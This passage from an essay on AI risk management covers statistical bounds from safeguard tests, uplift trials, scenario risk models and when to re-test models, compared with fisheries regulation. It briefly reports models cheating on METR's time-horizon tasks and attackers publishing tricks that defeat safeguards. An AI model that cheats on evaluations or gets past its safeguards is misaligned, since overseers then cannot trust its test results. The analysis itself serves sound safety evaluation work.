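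Small changes could reverse the decision to release. If newer models raised the median uplift by 10%, the developer could no longer release at a 20% tolerance. Even if the median stayed the same, applying old results to a new model adds uncertainty. If that uncertainty were independent and had a standard deviation of 0.3 on the log scale, the chance of exceeding the limit would rise from 13% to 21%, also above the tolerance.

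The forecasters expected slower change. After learning the trial's results, the median respondent predicted that 7% of people with AI would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. Compared with the 6.6% who succeeded without AI in 2025, those figures imply uplifts of about 1.1 and 1.7. The same people had forecast poorly before the trial, when their median forecast was 12% without AI and 27% with it. They overestimated AI's help that time, but one miss isn't enough to show that their 2030 forecasts are also too high. Parry and colleagues note that models' benchmark scores have outpaced most forecasters' expectations.

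Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. A developer deciding about a 2026 model should at least widen the distribution and probably also shift it upwards.

### What clean test runs can prove

Trials with people take months, but a developer can run thousands of automated tests on a model's safeguards in a day. If a system fails at rate q, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

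upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is close to 3/n.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The first row supports the claim that a system is "95% reliable with 95% confidence", and the second supports 99% reliability at the same confidence. If one test fails, the first claim requires 93 tests instead of 59, and the second requires 473 instead of 299.

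These bounds are weak for a product with many users. After 1,000 clean tests, a developer still can't exclude a failure rate of 0.3%, which would mean about 30,000 failures in ten million uses. That might be acceptable if a failure is an offensive reply. If one failure could help start an epidemic, the developer would need about 30 million clean tests to show, with 95% confidence, that ten million uses would produce less than one failure on average. As with reactor software, the remaining 5% of doubt could account for most of the expected harm.

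### Bounding a quantile of loss

When some failures are worse than others, testers can assign a loss to each result and bound a quantile of the losses. The largest loss in 59 independent tests is a 95% upper confidence bound on the 95th percentile, because the probability that all 59 losses fall below the true 95th percentile is only 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. With 1,000 tests, the 39th-largest loss is a valid bound and usually a much tighter one.

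Snell and colleagues built on this idea in a 2023 paper on *quantile risk control*. They use the ranked losses to put a confidence bound on the whole distribution, and therefore on all its quantiles at once. A developer can then compare settings, such as how readily a model refuses requests, and keep only those for which the bound on a chosen quantile is within the limit. If losses have a known maximum, the method can also bound expected shortfall. It doesn't assume that losses follow any particular distribution.

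More recent methods offer the same kind of guarantee for a simpler quantity, the share of a model's answers that are wrong. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *COIN*, let a model decline to answer when it is unsure:

1. The developer sets aside questions with known answers and records how uncertain the model is about each of its own answers.
2. For each possible cut-off, the developer counts the answers the model would give and how many of them are wrong.
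3. From these counts, the developer calculates an upper confidence bound on the true error rate.
4. The developer picks the most permissive cut-off whose bound is within the limit.

Suppose the limit is a 10% error rate and 7% of the test answers are wrong. With 500 answers, the 95% upper bound is about 9.2%, so the cut-off qualifies. With 100 answers, the bound is about 13% and the cut-off does not qualify, so a developer who tests less has to make the model decline more often.

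When a developer tries many cut-offs, one of them may pass by luck. If 20 systems each truly fail 5% of the time and each faces 59 tests, there is a 63% chance that at least one will pass every test. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) corrects for this by dividing the allowed chance of a false guarantee by the number of cut-offs. With 100 cut-offs, a developer would need 149 clean tests instead of 59 to support the same 5% bound. The same correction should apply when a company tries several safeguards and reports only the one that passed.

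Developers also use AI models to mark the tests. If a marker misses half of all failures, the highest failure rate that 1,000 apparently clean tests can't rule out would double from 0.3% to 0.6%. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies the same kind of bound to the marker's error rate. If the marker's uncertainty is above a cut-off, it searches the web and tries again. If its uncertainty is still above a second cut-off, it leaves the case to a person. The paper's proof covers cut-offs fixed in advance, but its main procedure searches for the best pair of cut-offs, so the paper also reports a stricter version that corrects for choosing them this way.

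### When use differs from the test

All these guarantees depend on the tests resembling real use. Dong and Shinnou require that the test data and the data in use come from the same distribution, and that the model and its settings stay fixed. A public release can break both requirements, because developers update their models and connect them to new tools, and users ask for things that no tester thought of.

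People who want to misuse a model also look for weaknesses the tests missed. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests and someone then publishes a trick that defeats its safeguards 80% of the time. If 1% of ten million uses involve the trick, the model will fail 80,000 times, although the test results seemed to limit failures to 30,000 with 95% confidence. That confidence level accounted only for chance in which test cases were drawn, so raising it to 99% would not have helped.

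Retesting on fresh samples of real use can catch gradual changes, such as a new group of customers. It is less useful against attackers, because they choose their requests after seeing the defences. A developer can pay outsiders to attack the system before release. Because those outsiders are not a random sample of later attackers, their success rate is useful evidence but does not give a confidence bound for real use.

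### Scenario models of harm

Analysts need a risk model to convert a test score into an amount of harm. SaferAI, whose proposed risk tolerances for AI companies also link capability to harm, describes how to build one in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). The paper recommends estimating the likelihood and severity of each step from hazard to harm, using data where they exist and structured questioning of experts where they don't. Benchmark scores provide evidence of what the AI model can do. A computer then draws a value for every uncertain quantity and calculates the resulting harm, repeating this many thousands of times to produce a distribution.

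Suppose a company wants to limit the yearly damage from cyberattacks that use its model. Analysts put the median number of attempts at 100, the chance of success at 5% and the loss from a successful attack at $10 million. The median yearly loss is then $50 million. They give the three estimates log standard deviations of 0.8, 0.6 and 1.0. The result depends heavily on whether the three tend to be high together:

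| Correlation between the estimates | 95th percentile of yearly loss | Chance of exceeding $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | $510 million | 5% |
| 0.5 | $1.3 billion | 12% |
| Perfect | $2.6 billion | 17% |

With a limit of $500 million and a tolerance of 10%, the company could release the model only if the estimates were nearly unrelated. They are unlikely to be, because a more capable model would probably attract more attackers and make each attack more likely to succeed. Touzet and colleagues argue that existing attempts to quantify AI risk tend to leave out such connections.

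Nobody has yet shown that these models predict real harm. Touzet and colleagues list a validated link between laboratory tests and real-world risk among the work still to do. Until then, reviewers can check individual steps, as the biology trial allowed them to. The median superforecaster expected 8% of novices to complete the core tasks without AI and 16% to complete them with it. The median virologist expected 30% and 40%, much further from the actual figures of 6.6% and 5.2%. The groups were small, so luck could explain some of the gap, but subject knowledge doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts. Analysts could give more weight to experts who have done well on questions with known answers.

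Agreement among experts can also be misleading. After the trial, respondents saw the results and each other's forecasts, and their estimates of outbreak risk moved much closer together. The trial gave them new evidence, but some may simply have moved towards the group. A narrower range makes a limit on a high percentile easier to meet, so a regulator who uses percentiles across experts should collect their answers before they confer.

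### When to test again during training

A developer that keeps training more capable models also has to decide when to test next. METR's *time horizon* is a common measure of progress. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Suppose a company has decided that a model with a 40-hour horizon needs stronger security, and its latest model has a horizon of 10 hours. The threshold is two doublings away, but METR's January 2026 figures give three different speeds:

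| Period used to fit the trend | Time for one doubling | Time for two |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 178 days |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 262 days |
| Since 2019 | about 196 days | about 393 days |

The company should test before the middle date, because testing too late means running a dangerous model without the right security, which is worse than using some staff time too early. If each day late is 19 times as bad as each day early, the cost-ratio formula puts the best test date at the 5th percentile of the crossing date. If the three dates are roughly the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of a lognormal distribution, the 5th percentile is about day 158.

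That distribution is a judgement, since the three trends share much of the same data. The more recent fits are also faster. If progress has sped up, 178 days may be the best central estimate, and with the same relative spread the 5th percentile falls to about day 107. If the starting measurement is wrong and the latest model's true horizon is 20 hours, only one doubling remains and both dates halve.

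Results also have to arrive in time. An eight-week trial would have to start by day 102 to finish by day 158, and METR reports that preparing the biology trial took four people more than a year. Effective safeguards can also take months to develop. The company should therefore start work on the trial and the safeguards well before its best estimate of when it will need them.

These differences in timing are small compared with the effect of one scoring decision. In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. METR said the figures were not robust. The lowest estimate is well below the 40-hour threshold, and the other two are above it. Even on the fastest trend, going from 11.3 to 270 hours would take more than 400 days, almost twice the gap between the earliest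 and latest dates in the table.

Choosing a higher quantile would rarely change the estimate as much as changing the scoring method does. The 95th percentile would be 24 times the median, the ratio of 270 hours to 11.3, only if the 95% interval spanned a factor of about 1,900. Setting a tolerance also doesn't determine which scoring method is right. An evaluator who sees more than a 10% chance that one of the two higher figures is right should fail the model at a 10% tolerance, however precise each figure is.

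Scoring cheating as failure makes a model that cheats look less capable and therefore safer. A company could avoid this by treating frequent cheating as a separate reason for more security. It should also decide on the scoring method before the test.

For a company worried that AI will speed up AI research, the time horizon is an indirect measure. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of a more direct measure. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, using one of two Anthropic models. Those using the newer Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

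A company can't yet use that 1.8-fold figure to determine whether it has reached a threshold such as a doubling of the pace of research. The figure is Fable 5's speed-up relative to Opus 4.6, so the speed-up over unaided work could be larger. If Opus 4.6 already made people 1.5 times as fast, Fable 5 would make them about 2.7 times as fast. The figure also covers only one task. If tasks like this take up half of researchers' time and the rest of their work doesn't speed up, a 1.8-fold speed-up on these tasks makes research as a whole only about 1.3 times as fast.

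### Where the fisheries comparison fails

Fishery managers can tolerate uncertain estimates partly because they keep getting new ones. On METR's trends, the time horizon of the best AI models grows by a factor of 1.40 every six weeks to three months. Edgar and colleagues found that successive fish assessments revised earlier estimates by the same factor on average. A fishery council can base several years of catches on one assessment, but an AI developer that relied on one for that long would be setting limits for models it had already replaced. METR's proposal to run large trials about twice a year, with quicker tests in between, would help, though its biology trial was already out of date when it ended.

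Feedback on the rarest harms may not arrive in time. If the yearly chance of a very large outbreak were 0.6% instead of 0.3%, there would still be a 94% chance of a decade without one, so ten years without one would barely distinguish the two rates. For frequent harms, such as fraud or minor hacking, AI may give better feedback than a fishery does, because a developer can log how people use a model and count incidents every week, while fishery managers can't count the fish directly.

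The second difference is that some AI decisions can't be reversed, whereas a council can usually repair overfishing by cutting later catches. A company can't recall a model whose weights it has published, and no later decision can undo an epidemic. But a company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the filters or withdraw the model within hours, much faster than a fish stock can rebuild. METR limits its proposal for twice-yearly trials to cases like this, where the risk between trials is tolerable.

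US fishery law also makes outside scientists estimate the overfishing limit, while an AI company usually assesses its own models. Some companies do bring in outside testers, such as SecureBio, which tested an unreleased model on virology troubleshooting and found that it outperformed all the experts. But an outside test is only one input, and the company still decides how to turn the score into a risk estimate and how much risk to accept.

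After reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks from Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR urged the company to commission independent risk assessments and develop new tests with outside groups. MCNAIR noted that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known weapons. The company therefore assessed whether the model could replace expert researchers or speed up their work. The best evidence comes from trials with novices, which can't test this and concern a threshold that the leading models have already passed. METR expects trials with experts to be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

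Touzet and colleagues suggest an arrangement closer to the one in fisheries. Developers would model the risk, independent experts would audit the model, and regulators would compare the result with a tolerance set in advance. An audit wouldn't remove honest error, since outside scientists have also overestimated fish stocks, but it would make it harder for developers to pick a convenient answer. The auditors would need a say in what to measure and how to score it. At a 10% tolerance, the same model could pass or fail depending on whether the developer chose the core tasks or a typical task, and the choice of how to score cheating could change its time horizon by a factor of more than 20.
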